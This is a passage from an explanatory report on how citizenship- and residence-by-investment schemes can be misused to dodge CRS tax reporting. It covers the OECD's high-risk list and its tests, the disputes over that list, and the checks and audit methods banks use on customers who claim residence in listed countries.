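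The most thorough official study, *Misuse of Citizenship and Residency by Investment Programmes* (2023), has a similar emphasis. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, wrote it jointly with the OECD. When announcing the report, FATF warned that the schemes attract criminals and corrupt officials who want to escape justice and launder billions of dollars. One case study in the report concerns foreign investors who paid far more than market value for property that qualified them for Cypriot nationality. An inflated price can be a sign of laundering, but it is not evidence of a false tax residence.

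IMI Daily's *How to Interpret the FATF-OECD Report* complains that the case studies give only a country as their source, which makes them hard to verify. IMI Daily writes for the investment migration industry and has an interest in playing down abuse, but the complaint is reasonable because, without a case number or the name of a court, readers cannot check what the investigators established about a suspect's motive.

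### What volunteered reports can show

The OECD's public disclosure facility has a different weakness. A report to it can show that an adviser is selling a particular arrangement and explain how it works, especially if the informant attaches a brochure or an email. This helps officials decide what banks should check.

Reports of abuse are poor evidence of how often people use investor citizenship to hide accounts. People who have successfully hidden an account have no reason to report it, and neither do the advisers who helped them. Competitors, former employees and campaigners have more reason to come forward, but several of them may report the same widely advertised scheme. Few reports could mean that abuse is rare or that the people involved are discreet. Even with a hundred reports, an official would not know what share of customers they concerned.

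### Data that would settle the scale

More recent deposit figures would be a fairly easy way to test whether evaders or ordinary business caused the rise. Langenmayr and Zyska's data end in December 2018, two months after the OECD named the high-risk schemes and before Cyprus closed its scheme at the end of 2020. If evaders were responsible, haven deposits from the listed countries should have fallen, or grown more slowly, once banks began to question these customers. The bank checks should have made little difference if the cause was ordinary business. Figures for St Kitts and Nevis and Antigua and Barbuda would also help, because they issued so many of the passports.

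Directly measuring how often investor citizenship is used to hide accounts would require data on named individuals. The government of a scheme country has a list of the people it has made citizens, and its tax authority may receive CRS reports on account holders who claim to live there. It could match the two lists by name, date of birth and place of birth, then use border records to help identify which of the matched account holders had never spent much time in the country. It could ask the tax authority in each of these people's previous countries whether they were still resident there and whether they had declared the account. A scheme country that receives no CRS data would have to give its list to the tax authorities in the countries where the banks are.

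Tax authorities could estimate the share of misdirected reports to within about five percentage points by checking a random sample of 400 account holders. To estimate the money involved, they should sample a larger proportion of the biggest accounts, because a few people may hold most of it. The data are confidential, so the authorities would have to do the matching themselves and publish only the totals. Countries that earn much of their revenue from selling passports have little incentive to volunteer for such a check.

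## Identifying risky schemes and pressing the countries that sell them

When the OECD began sorting investment schemes in 2018, it had tips about abuse but no count of misdirected reports, so it could not rank schemes by how often people misused them. Instead, it looked for features that would help someone misstate their tax residence. It analysed over 100 schemes, all in jurisdictions committed to the CRS, and listed those that failed both a tax test and a presence test.

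### The 10% and 90-day tests

A scheme fails the tax test if it gives the buyer access to a personal income tax rate of less than 10% on offshore financial assets. It fails the presence test if it does not require the buyer to spend at least 90 days in the country. The OECD does not specify the period in which the 90 days must fall, but it suggests that banks ask their customers a similar question about the previous year.

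The tax test is based on the assumption that people who want to get round the CRS also want to avoid tax in the country where they claim to live. Most of these people are also assumed to be unwilling to change their lives by moving, so the presence test, which looks for a rule that makes them spend a quarter of the year abroad, should put many of them off. A scheme with either obstacle, tax or required presence, stays off the list.

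The table applies the tests to three schemes.

| Scheme | Tax on offshore financial assets | Required presence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanuatu, citizenship through the Development Support Programme | None | None | High risk |
| Malta, citizenship through the Individual Investor Programme | Low | Less than 90 days | High risk |
| Monaco, residence | None | 90 days | Passes |

Vanuatu is the simplest case, since it has no income tax and buyers need not live there. Malta has an income tax, but it combined a low rate on income from foreign assets with lenient rules on how long buyers had to stay, according to MaltaToday's *Malta’s low tax on foreign assets makes golden passport ‘high-risk’, says OECD*. Buyers paid EUR 650,000 for Maltese citizenship, or just over EUR 1 million with the compulsory property and investments. Monaco, like Vanuatu, has no personal income tax, but according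 to the Tax Justice Network, the OECD considers it safe because it requires 90 days' presence.

Somebody who spends 90 days a year in Monaco can spend the other 275 at home, where she would probably still be tax resident. The presence test therefore measures how inconvenient a scheme is to use, and a scheme can pass it without making its users' declarations of tax residence any more likely to be true.

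The tax test has a similar gap. Suppose the German woman with USD 5 million abroad buys citizenship in a country that taxes foreign interest at 12%, a rate high enough to pass the test. Even if she pays that tax, she owes USD 18,000 a year instead of USD 39,560 in Germany, so she recovers a purchase price of USD 200,000 in a little over nine years. If she is also hiding USD 2 million of unpaid tax on the capital, the 12% hardly matters to her.

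The Voice St. Lucia, a Caribbean newspaper, quoted an earlier version of the OECD's criteria, which counted it against a scheme if the country did not receive CRS data. Telling the buyer's original country of tax residence about the grant counted in a scheme's favour, as did marking tax residence certificates to show that the holder had obtained residence through a scheme. The final criteria leave out whether a country receives data, although account holders can avoid being reported at all by falsely claiming to live in a country that has chosen not to receive it.

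### How many schemes the OECD listed

Accounts of the OECD's list of 16 October 2018 differ on its length. The OECD (2018) named 21 jurisdictions in its announcement that day. The original table, reproduced in TaxConnections' *OECD Reports Countries With Citizenship Schemes*, contains 36 schemes because several jurisdictions had more than one. Vanuatu and the Turks and Caicos Islands had four each.

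Austaxpolicy's total of 35 schemes in 20 countries is also correct, but for the following day, after the OECD had removed Monaco and its one scheme. Some accounts mention 22 jurisdictions, which may be a confusion with the 22 schemes in the main table of a later version.

Malta had some warning. Lovin Malta's *Malta’s OECD Blacklisting* reports that the OECD's tax centre wrote to the country's finance minister about the scheme in May 2018.

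The list soon shrank. The latest full copy is in *Rezidență/cetățenie prin scheme de investiții*, a guidance note that Romania's tax authority, ANAF, appears to have issued in December 2024. It compares with the original list as follows.

| What happened | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Left within six days | Colombia, Mauritius, Monaco, Montserrat |
| Left later | Malaysia, Qatar |
| Still listed in the Romanian copy | Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Bahrain, Barbados, Cyprus, Dominica, Grenada, Malta, Panama, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, Seychelles, the Turks and Caicos Islands, the United Arab Emirates, Vanuatu |

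The OECD also dropped three schemes in jurisdictions that stayed on the list: a residence scheme in St Kitts and Nevis, one of the two Seychelles investor visas, and one of the four certificates in the Turks and Caicos Islands. That left 25 schemes in 15 jurisdictions. Pascal Saint-Amans, then the OECD's tax director, gave the same number of schemes in IFC Review's *OECD addresses tax transparency risks linked to citizenship and residence by investment*, so most of the changes came early.

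The Romanian copy has no schemes that the original table lacked, although the OECD had promised to keep updating its analysis. It still includes the Cypriot citizenship scheme, which Cyprus closed at the end of 2020. One reason to keep a closed scheme on the list is that people who bought passports before it closed can still show them to a bank. But the list had lost 11 of its 36 schemes and gained none while countries were still opening new ones, so it probably did not keep up with the market.

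In June 2026, the Tax Justice Network counted 13 listed jurisdictions. It did not name them all, so two more may have left the list since the Romanian copy, or the network may have counted differently, for example by leaving out Panama.

### Why countries left the list

In a statement of 17 October, quoted in WIC News' *Basis for OECD “High-Risk” List for CRS Unclear*, the OECD said it had removed Monaco because Monaco had supplied further information confirming that it tells "all existing jurisdictions of residence" about relevant applicants. The Government of Monaco's *OECD* (2018), a press release issued the next day, explains the removal differently, maintaining that Monaco has no procedure for granting residence or citizenship in exchange for a financial contribution and that the OECD acknowledged its points.

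If Monaco has no investment scheme, the OECD was wrong to list it. If Monaco has a scheme but warns the applicant's home country, the OECD was right about the scheme's basic features but overlooked a safeguard. The 90-day rule that the Tax Justice Network mentions would be a third explanation, and the OECD's statement does refer in general terms to Monaco's residence requirements.

Mauritius left the list on 22 October, according to Intercontinental Trust's *Mauritius Residence Schemes*. Rosemont's *Monaco* reports that Mauritius and other countries had agreed to share applicants' details with the relevant tax authorities. Both companies advise clients in this business, so the explanation is second-hand, but it fits the OECD's statement on Monaco.

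In the week of these removals, the Tax Justice Network complained that the OECD had published no reasons for them. The complaint was too sweeping in Monaco's case but partly justified for the others. A promise to share information is also weaker than proof that a country is sharing it, and six days is hardly long enough for the OECD to check how the arrangement works in practice.

### Whether the list was too short

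The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, published its own list of 56 risky jurisdictions in March 2018. When the OECD later published its list, the group objected that it left out more than 30 of these, including the Cayman Islands, Belize, Costa Rica and Samoa. The group also argued that countries could lobby their way off the OECD's list and that the checks the OECD proposed for banks were too weak.

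The two lists differ in length partly because the organisations set out to list different things. Knobel and Heitmüller started with all the jurisdictions that offered citizenship or residence for money and ranked them by risk, with countries that were outside the CRS or had chosen not to receive its data at the top. They left out the United States because its green card would be a poor tool for avoiding a report. The OECD considered only jurisdictions that had committed to the CRS and then applied its two tests, so a jurisdiction's absence from the shorter list does not in itself show that the OECD overlooked it.

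But some omissions are hard to explain. The Tax Justice Network considered the risk to European tax revenues particularly high in Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, because they combined lenient residence rules with a weak or incomplete personal income tax. The OECD listed Cyprus and Malta but not Ireland. It named the schemes that failed its tests, but did not publish the tax rate or presence rule it had found for each. It did not name the schemes that passed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Ireland passed one of the tests or the OECD made a mistake.

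By 2026 the Tax Justice Network was using a narrower definition of high risk, covering jurisdictions that have a scheme requiring less than 183 days' presence and either have no personal income tax or have chosen not to receive CRS data. Of the 141 jurisdictions it assesses, 21 meet this definition. Only 15 have both a golden visa scheme and no personal income tax, so at least six must be on the list because they chose not to receive data.

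These criteria are stricter than the OECD's on presence and more lenient on tax. The Tax Justice Network rates Monaco high risk because its 90-day presence requirement falls short of 183 days. It rates Cyprus a lower risk than the OECD does because Cyprus has an income tax, though with important exemptions. That seems too generous, since somebody hiding an account benefits from the exemptions whatever the ordinary rate is. However, a country's choice not to receive data deserves the weight the Tax Justice Network gives it.

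Kuwait and Nauru are the newest additions to its high-risk group. Both chose not to receive data and recently began offering a scheme. Neither appears in the Romanian copy of the OECD's list. The Tax Justice Network found 73 jurisdictions with lax citizenship or residence rules in 2021 and 81 in 2026.

Saint-Amans wrote that the OECD intended to extend its analysis to schemes in countries outside the CRS. In the Romanian copy, the OECD still described its analysis as covering schemes in jurisdictions committed to the CRS, so the list apparently did not yet reflect the extension.

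No list of investment schemes can cover every route to a second citizenship or residence. *Citizenship by Investment, Residency by Investment and Money Laundering* (2024) notes that Cambodia was the main country where suspects in the Singapore laundering case had bought citizenship. Cambodia does not appear in the FATF and OECD report on misuse, and it was not on the OECD's 2018 list. A list of investment schemes would also have missed the business route that the suspects used to obtain residence in Singapore.

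The Tax Justice Network suggested that financial centres such as Switzerland and the United States publish deposits by the owner's country of residence. If people who claimed to live in Vanuatu held billions in Swiss banks, officials could compare the sum with the country's population and investigate. Langenmayr and Zyska's deposit study used a similar method. The published figures would let the OECD choose which schemes to treat as risky based partly on evidence of their use. The comparison works less well for places like Malta, where ordinary finance could account for a large sum.

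### Whether the list was too long

WIC News, a Caribbean outlet sympathetic to citizenship schemes, argued that the OECD should not have listed Dominica. An investor there receives a certificate of naturalisation and can use it to apply for a passport, but neither document establishes where she is tax resident. To get a certificate of tax residence, she would have to spend more than 180 days a year in Dominica, so she would actually be living there.

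An adviser writing for CC Malta also accused the OECD of confusing investment schemes with tax residence. He was sure that banks would not accept an identity card alone as evidence of a customer's tax residence, and pointed out that they already had a duty to apply the CRS properly.

The legal point is correct, and the OECD had already made it in its consultation paper, but the OECD was concerned about how a customer might use the documents. The banks' existing duties are a better objection, because careful banks would question a customer whose only tie to Dominica was a passport. But if all banks did so, the list would add very little to their work. The deposit study also found its effect for citizenship schemes but not for residence schemes, the opposite of what WIC News' argument would predict.

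By January 2026, St. Kitts and Nevis, which sells citizenship, had accepted much of the OECD's case. Its Inland Revenue Department's *Citizenship and Residency by Investment Schemes and their Implications for CRS Compliance* (2026) tells local banks not to rely solely on a passport or residence card from a country with an investment scheme. It defends the schemes as legitimate but acknowledges that people have abused some of them to misrepresent where they owe tax.

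WIC News also cited Caribbean countries' thorough vetting of applicants. A main applicant paid about USD 7,500 for checks that included private investigators and Interpol. Such vetting is designed to find criminals, so someone with a clean record and an undeclared account abroad could pass. But St Lucia also required applicants to supply their residence history, bank statements and details of other passports. A government with this information already has most of what it would need to warn an applicant's home country.

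Critics of the list also asked why it left out rich countries. The US EB-5 investor visa was outside the analysis because the United States does not take part in the CRS. The omission of the United Kingdom's investor visa, which required an investment of GBP 2 million, is harder to explain. Some wealthy foreigners living in Britain paid tax on foreign income only if they brought it into the country, much like X in his scheme country. Investors who wanted to settle permanently had to spend a good part of each year there, which may be why the OECD left the scheme off the list, but it did not give a reason. The United Kingdom closed the visa in 2022 and ended that tax treatment in 2025.

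The OECD told its critics that it had not drawn up a blacklist. In its statement of 17 October 2018, it said that the list's "sole objective" was to give financial institutions the right tools to identify customers who might misuse a scheme. Saint-Amans later said that the OECD did not mean to insult anybody or question whether the schemes were legitimate.

The right length for the list depends partly on what happens after a scheme is listed. If a bank only asks a customer a few more questions, there is a case for a long list, because a mistaken listing does little harm to an honest investor, while a missed scheme can leave a tax authority without a report for years. But governments cared enough about their reputations to demand removal within days, so a mistaken listing harms a country more than the OECD's description implies. The OECD could have answered complaints from both sides by publishing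 its findings on each scheme.

### Telling the home country about each grant

Before the list appeared, several jurisdictions had promised to tell an investor's original country of tax residence about the investor's new status. The OECD calls this spontaneous exchange because the tax authority sends the information without waiting for a request. In X's case, the scheme country would ask him where he was tax resident when he applied, then tell the tax authority there that he had obtained a residence permit. His home country could then check whether he had really left and ask him about foreign accounts.

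Notification works even if the bank suspects nothing, and a single notice can cover every account the investor later opens. It also gives evaders less reason to buy the papers. People who want a second passport for travel have less to fear from notification, at least if they trust their own government, but it may endanger buyers seeking an escape from political persecution if the government they fear learns of their plans.

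The Tax Justice Network illustrated another weakness with the example of Otto Müller, a German resident who acquires papers from St Kitts and uses them to open a Swiss account. Even if St Kitts tells Germany about the papers, the Swiss bank does not know that he still lives in Germany, so it sends his account data to St Kitts. Germany then knows about the papers but not the account. The group therefore proposed that St Kitts forward any account data it receives about him to Germany.

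That would close the gap in Otto's case, but countries that have chosen not to receive CRS data would have nothing to forward. The multilateral tax convention underlying most of these exchanges also generally requires a country to get the sender's permission before passing data to a third country, so Switzerland would have to agree before St Kitts could forward the report.

This depends on the applicant naming her real home country. If she already has papers from another scheme, she could name that country instead, and the notice would go there. The country she is applying to could compare her answer with her residence history, but it earns money from each approval and has little incentive to check carefully.

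Monaco's arrangement is the clearest case of adoption, because the OECD confirmed it when it removed the country from its list. Mauritius and others agreed to do the same, and Saint-Amans wrote that several jurisdictions were putting the measure into practice, but he did not name them or say how many notices they had sent. WIC News claimed that many countries that sell citizenship had made the commitment, yet all five Eastern Caribbean sellers were still on the Romanian copy of the list. Either those five had not carried out the commitment or the OECD did not think it sufficient.

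The Tax Justice Network would also like countries to publish the names of everyone who buys a passport or residence permit, so that banks could compare them with their customer lists. Dates of birth would help distinguish people with the same name. Publication would inform banks that a notice between tax authorities does not reach, but it would intrude much more on the privacy of honest buyers.

### Marked papers and real presence

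If a document is marked as issued under an investment scheme, a bank can see directly how its holder obtained it. Panama is the only country for which the OECD lists documents marked this way. Its identity cards carry a different reference code for each of three investment permits, and the code for investors in reforestation, for example, is "PRP-FOR". The OECD therefore treats only the cards with these codes as high risk, so other residents of Panama can use their cards without raising the question of whether they obtained residence by investing.

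Marks would be most useful on passports, because the deposit study found an effect only for citizenship. But the OECD's provision for marked papers covers residence documents, and its list includes no marked passport. A country has a commercial reason to refuse to mark passports, since border officials could also see the mark and might treat investors less favourably than other citizens. Many passports give the holder's place of birth, which can suggest that the nationality was bought, but many people become citizens of a foreign country through marriage or long residence.

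St Kitts and Nevis has a partial substitute. In a bulletin to the country's banks, its tax authority encourages them to contact the government's citizenship unit, or to ask the customer for confirmation of when she obtained her passport. This is of little help in Otto's case, because his account is in Switzerland.

A requirement to live in the scheme country would do more, because an evader would have to make the change in her life that she wanted to avoid. A country would need to require 90 days of presence to pass the OECD's test, and about half the year to make it likely that a buyer had moved there. Apart from Monaco's existing rule, the published reasons for removals don't include any case of a country requiring more presence. A draft agreement among the Eastern Caribbean countries in 2025 proposed that new citizens spend 30 days there during their first five years, an average of six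 days a year.

Governments hesitate to adopt strict presence rules because most buyers do not want to move. The Tax Justice Network cites reports that passport sales have provided up to a third of Dominica's gross domestic product in recent years, and a strict rule could cost the country much of that income.

### Security, citizenship law and visa pressure

Many of the larger changes since 2018 have come from governments worried about crime, border control or the meaning of citizenship. FATF warned that criminals could use the schemes to launder money, flee justice and enter third countries. Its joint report with the OECD recommended several layers of vetting for applicants. Better vetting can keep out fugitives, but it does little to stop an applicant with no criminal record who plans to omit her home country from a bank form.

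Five Eastern Caribbean countries (Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Lucia) agreed in 2025 to set up a common regulator for their citizenship schemes, with powers over vetting standards and the agents who sell the passports. A common regulator makes it harder for an applicant rejected by one country to succeed in another. The regulator could also make all five countries notify applicants' home tax authorities in the same way, but that would be a separate duty.

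St Kitts and Nevis now also requires investors to provide biometric data, such as fingerprints. This helps officials recognise people who have changed their names or applied under a false identity. Otto Müller uses his real identity, so a Swiss bank could not learn from his fingerprints that he still lives in Germany.

The common minimum price of USD 200,000 may have had more effect on evasion, even if the governments had other reasons for it. In the earlier example from Langenmayr and Zyska's model, doubling the price from USD 100,000 also doubles the capital income at which a passport becomes worth buying, to about USD 1.33 million. The higher price would deter some people with smaller accounts, but not the richest evaders.

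In Europe, the decisive argument was about citizenship. On 29 April 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Malta* that Malta had broken EU law by operating its 2020 investor citizenship scheme, the successor to the one the OECD had listed. The Court held that Malta had turned nationality, and with it EU citizenship, into a commercial transaction, and that this was incompatible with the solidarity between a state and its citizens and with the trust between member states. Malta changed its law that summer to end the investment route to citizenship.

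The ruling closed the passport scheme that mattered most in the deposit study, although it was not decided on tax grounds. It did not cancel passports Malta had already issued, and because it concerned citizenship, Malta could still offer residence to investors.

Foreign governments have pressed other sellers by restricting travel by those countries' citizens. The EU began to suspend visa-free entry for Vanuatu's citizens in 2022 and ended it in December 2024. The United Kingdom imposed visa requirements on citizens of Dominica and Vanuatu in July 2023, blaming abuse of the two countries' citizenship schemes. In December 2025, the United States announced visa restrictions on citizens of Antigua and Barbuda and of Dominica, citing the sale of citizenship without residence. The EU also changed its rules in 2025 so that it can suspend visa-free travel for a country that sells citizenship to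 people with no genuine link to it.

Visa sanctions are a strong threat to countries that sell passports because most buyers want easier travel, but they are poorly targeted at tax evasion. Someone who wants a passport only to show to a bank does not need it to enter Europe and can keep travelling on her original one. She could even pay less if a sanctioned country cuts its price to win back customers. A government that wanted to keep its visa-free access could respond only by vetting applicants more strictly, without telling its new citizens' home countries about them.

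## Checking a customer who claims residence in a listed country

A bank officer has to decide whether to accept a self-certification from a customer who bought a passport. The OECD's list helps the officer identify claims that need further questions. But it doesn't show which customers bought their residence, because a Dubai hotel worker and an investor who bought a Dubai flat for the visa both claim residence in a listed country.

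### When a bank has reason to know

A bank can't rely on a form it has reason to know is wrong, even if nobody there knows it is. According to the OECD's commentary on the CRS, a bank has reason to know if a reasonably prudent person in its position would question the customer's claim. It also has reason to know if something in the account file conflicts with the claim, so an officer can't defend accepting the form by saying he overlooked a foreign address there.

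The bank is responsible for more information than the officer has read. If the customer's relationship manager knows that she lives in Brussels, the bank is treated as knowing it too. If the bank pays another firm to collect and review its forms, it is also treated as knowing what that firm knows. A missing taxpayer number gives the bank reason to know if the customer names a reportable country that issues numbers to all its tax residents. The bank need not check that a number has the right format. EY (2026) reports that the amended CRS and recent activity by foreign tax authorities have drawn new attention to accounts without these numbers.

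The test depends heavily on what information the bank has about the customer. In the OECD's example, X passed because nothing in his file pointed to his home country. The list matters most in cases like his, because it gives the bank a reason to look further when nothing in the file contradicts the customer's claim.

Under the commentary, banks should use the list when deciding whether they have reason to know. A bank that doubts a customer's tax residence because she claims to live in a listed country should not rely on her form until it has taken further measures. The commentary does not settle whether the listing is enough to create a doubt by itself. A prudent bank would assume that it is, because asking further questions takes little effort and a supervisor can easily find every customer who named a listed country.

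### The four questions

The OECD gives four example questions that a bank might ask. It expects supporting documents where they are relevant but does not say which ones, so the table lists evidence that a careful officer might request.

| Question | Answer that raises doubt | Evidence that can test it | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you get your residence rights through a CBI or RBI scheme? | "Yes", or "no" from somebody with a new passport and no other tie to the country | Letter of grant, certificate of naturalisation, code on the identity card | Disregard the scheme papers as evidence of where she lives and ask for other proof |
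| Do you have residence rights in any other country? | "Yes", or "no" from somebody with a second nationality | All passports and permits, place of birth | Ask whether she is tax resident there and, if not, when and how that ended |
| Did you spend more than 90 days in any other country last year? | "Yes", or a "no" that leaves much of the year unexplained | Tickets, leases, card payments, passport stamps | Ask for a calendar of the year and evidence of her main home |
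| Where did you file personal income tax returns last year? | A country missing from the form, or "nowhere" | The latest return or tax assessment | Get that country's taxpayer number and a corrected form, or proof that she filed as a non-resident |

The first question covers only residence rights, so a customer who bought a passport might answer no in good faith. The officer should therefore also ask about citizenship. A yes to either question means that her permit or passport is weak evidence of where she lives, but it is not a sign of evasion.

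An investor who keeps her original nationality usually keeps the right to live in that country, so the truthful answer to the second question is often "yes". That answer is useful only if the officer then asks where she actually lives. A "no" can be more revealing, especially if the bank has a copy of her other passport.

The 90-day question is easy to get round. A customer who spent 89 days at home can truthfully answer no, even if her house and family are there and her home country still treats her as a tax resident. But if she spent no more than 90 days in any one country, including the scheme country, she must have divided the year among at least five. Some people do live like that, but an officer who asks for a list of countries and dates will quickly find out whether she can describe such a year.

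Tax returns are probably the best evidence of the four, because many people who hide a foreign account still file a return at home and leave the account out. However, a return filed last year usually covers the year before, so somebody who has just moved will truthfully say she filed in her old country. A landlord may have to file in a country where she has never lived, and it is normal for a resident of Vanuatu, which has no income tax, to have filed nowhere. The officer therefore needs to see which year the return covers and whether the customer filed it as a resident.

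### What the bank must do with a remaining doubt

A bank can resolve a doubt about a customer's residence by obtaining a corrected self-certification. Otherwise it needs a reasonable explanation, with documents where appropriate, and must keep a copy or a note of the explanation and any documents. The OECD's commentary gives the example of a diplomat whose home address conflicts with the country on her form. Her diplomatic passport explains the conflict, so the bank can accept the form. Visiting students and people who work across a border may have similar explanations. An investor's flat in the scheme country is a much weaker explanation, because owning it does not explain why she would have stopped being tax resident at home.

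The bank should normally obtain the form on the day it opens the account. In the few cases where it cannot obtain or check the form in time, it has up to 90 days, or less if it must report sooner. The Mauritius Revenue Authority is stricter and expects banks to finish checking the form before the customer can pay in or transfer any money.

If the bank has no valid form when it must report, the amended CRS requires it to treat the account temporarily as an older one and search its own records for foreign ties. A customer who refuses to answer may therefore escape a report if her file shows no foreign ties, but she gains little by refusing if it contains, for example, a Belgian address. The OECD intends this procedure for exceptional cases, so a bank should not use it to keep a customer whose answers it does not believe.

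In 2018, the four questions appeared only in the OECD's published answers to banks, where the OECD wrote that banks "may consider" asking them. Hollenstein (2018) pointed out in *OECD clamps down on tax residence schemes* that no country had put the new guidance into its CRS legislation. The 2023 amendments moved the questions into the official commentary and added an instruction that banks not rely on the form until they have taken further measures. According to Rosemont, the amendments took effect in most jurisdictions on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Cyprus Tax Agency Announces Entry Into Force of DAC8 Amendment Law* (2026) gives the same date for the Cypriot law that implements DAC8, the corresponding EU directive.

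The change is limited, because the reason-to-know test already applied and the four questions are still only examples. But a bank that has a doubt of this kind must now make further inquiries, and a customer who completes a new form can no longer cite a treaty tiebreaker to leave out her home country.

### The Cypriot notice of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, the Cypriot Tax Department told banks how to deal with customers who claim tax residence in a listed country. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, the procedure applied to new customers from that day, and banks have until 5 December 2026 to apply it to existing customers who have declared such residence. If a bank corrects an old report on an existing customer or files a new one as a result, it must email the department under the subject line "CBI/RBI-CRS".

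Accounts differ on whether the notice requires banks to ask the questions. The article on Mondaq repeats the OECD's 2018 wording, under which banks may consider asking them. A news agency report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis says that banks must ask them and that the list is not exhaustive. Politis' English-language article *Cyprus Warns Banks Over Investment Citizenship Tax Risks* says that banks "will be expected to" ask. A bank should assume that the questions are compulsory. Deloitte warns that the Tax Department may audit institutions and fine those that fail to apply the required checks.

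In June 2026 the Tax Justice Network said the OECD still graded Cyprus as high-risk. Read literally, the notice would therefore require Cypriot banks to question everyone who declares tax residence in Cyprus, which is hardly practical. But they should question a foreigner who has an investor's permit and claims to live only in Cyprus, because in the OECD's second example Y avoided a report by posing as a local resident.

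### How guidance in other countries differs

St Kitts and Nevis, which is also on the latest full copy of the list, has a broader rule. The St. Kitts and Nevis Inland Revenue Department's *Common Reporting Standard (CRS) Guidance for Financial Institutions* (2025) requires enhanced checks on any account holder or controlling person who used an investment scheme, whereas the Cypriot procedure depends on the country where the customer claims to live. If somebody with a bought Dominican passport claims to live in Monaco, which is not on the list, a bank in St Kitts should still investigate, but a bank in Cyprus would have to rely on the general reason-to-know test.

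Banks in St Kitts must also ask for independent proof of tax residence, such as a certificate, tax filings or evidence of physical presence. The guidance includes a list of warning signs:

- a sudden change of residence
- taxpayer numbers that do not match
- nominees who hold assets or positions for somebody else
- movements of money that the customer cannot explain

Other parts of the guidance are less helpful. When a customer claims to live only in St Kitts, the guidance suggests that the bank confirm this with documents such as a passport and proof of address, but it later warns that papers from the citizenship scheme are not sufficient evidence. It also accepts a tax residence certificate as independent proof, although X had a genuine one. For customers with ties to two countries, it still explains how treaty tests select one of them, but under the amended CRS the result no longer settles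 what they must declare.

Countries differ in how strongly they instruct institutions to make this check. KPMG's *France* (2025) reports that guidelines of July 2025 require French institutions to carry out additional verification if a customer claims tax residence in a high-risk jurisdiction. According to the Australian Taxation Office's *What is the Common Reporting Standard*, Australian institutions "should consider" the OECD's analysis. Some banks have made the check part of their paperwork. Rencap Bank, in Russia, has a form called *Common Reporting Standard (CRS) Due Diligence for Citizenship / Residency by Investment* (2026), which applies to anybody who declares tax residence in a listed country.

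### One customer file, from claim to report

Suppose Sofie, a Belgian citizen, applies to a bank in Limassol in September 2026 to deposit EUR 2 million. She names the United Arab Emirates as her only tax residence. She supplies her Belgian passport, an Emirati residence card and the title deed to a flat in Dubai. The money will come from a bank in Antwerp.

The officer finds the Emirati residence scheme on the OECD's list and asks the four questions. Sofie says she obtained her residence by buying the flat and has no residence rights elsewhere. She spent 120 days in Belgium last year and filed a tax return there. She explains that the return covered 2024 and that she moved to Dubai in January 2025.

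Her second answer is wrong, since a Belgian citizen may live in Belgium, but she may have misunderstood the question. Her explanation of the tax return is plausible. The 120 days in Belgium are not enough to show that she is tax resident there, and the transfer from Antwerp could be the savings of someone who has left. The officer still has grounds for doubt, so he asks for proof that she has taken her name off the Belgian population register and for any Belgian tax return covering 2025.

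Sofie sends her tax return for 2025, filed in the summer of 2026, in which she declared herself a resident of Belgium. This contradicts her account of the move, so the officer cannot accept her form. The bank's duty is to judge whether the form is reasonable, so he does not have to work out whether Belgian law makes her a resident.

The officer asks Sofie for a new self-certification. She names both countries and adds her Belgian taxpayer number. He keeps the old form, her answers, the return and a note explaining why he rejected her first claim. In 2027 the bank reports the account to the Cypriot Tax Department, which has until the end of September to send the data to Belgium.

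If Sofie had instead produced proof that she left the Belgian register in January 2025 and a non-resident tax return for that year, the officer could have accepted her original form. If she had refused to send anything, he should not have relied on the form, and declining the account would have been simplest.

### What a flag means in a sample of 200

Some evaders will get through the questions, and some honest customers will give answers that raise doubts. Suppose 200 customers claim to live in a listed country and 20 of them are hiding another tax residence. The officer flags any customer whose answers leave a doubt that needs documents to resolve, and in this example he flags 30.

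| | Hiding another tax residence | Not hiding one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Of the 30 customers the officer flags, 12 are hiding a residence. The chance that a flagged customer is hiding one is therefore 40%, up from 10% before the officer asks any questions. A flagged customer is still probably honest, and if the bank turned away everyone it flagged, it would lose 18 honest customers to stop 12 evaders. The officer should therefore ask flagged customers for documents. The other eight evaders are not flagged, and they make up nearly 5% of the customers who pass.

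The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common evasion is. If only four of the 200 were evaders and the questions worked equally well, the officer would flag about 22 people, of whom two or three would be hiding a residence. A bank with few evaders could therefore ask the questions properly and still find that nearly every flag was a false alarm.

A real bank does not know how many evaders it has missed. To find out, an auditor would have to check some of the unflagged customers using evidence other than their answers. If she checked 34 of the 170, she should expect to find one or two of the eight evaders, but there is a 16% chance that she would find none. Finding none is therefore only weak evidence that the bank has missed nobody.

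### How the check fails, and the signs in an audit

A customer who has signed a false form has little reason to answer the four questions truthfully, but she may find it hard to behave consistently with her answers for years. An auditor can compare her answers with her card payments, her login locations and the address to which the bank sends her new cards. If she said she was rarely in Belgium but uses her card in Ghent every week, the bank's records conflict with her answer. The questions also make it harder for her to claim later that she misunderstood the form, since she would have to explain several false answers.

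Advisers can prepare customers for the questions, because the OECD has published them. A coached customer may answer them well, so coaching is easier to detect when an auditor compares many files. She might find the same phrases in several files, identical bundles of documents, or an unusual number of customers who spent 85 to 89 days in their home country. Sorting the files by the agent who introduced each customer would help her find these patterns. The patterns may also mean that the bank has to disclose an arrangement under the model disclosure rules.

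Coaching can also make a bank's figures look better. If it cut the number of evaders flagged in the sample from 12 to six, the bank would flag 24 people instead of 30 and miss 14 evaders instead of eight. A manager who saw only the number of flags might conclude that the bank now had fewer evaders.

A relationship manager whose bonus depends on new deposits also has an interest in the outcome. He might suggest answers that avoid a flag, or fill in the country of tax residence himself, which the CRS does not allow. An auditor should compare how often each manager flags customers with similar profiles. If the average is 15% and one manager flags 2%, she should read his files closely. She should also look for forms changed soon after the customer gave an awkward answer, and for cases where the manager who brought in the account also approved it.

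A more common failure is collecting too little evidence. The officer asks the questions, ticks four boxes and adds a copy of the residence permit that prompted the questions. An auditor can test for this by giving the file to a second officer who has never met the customer. If the second officer can't work out why the bank accepted the claim, the first either did not resolve the doubt or did not record how he resolved it, and a supervisor will have trouble telling which.

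### What supervisors have found

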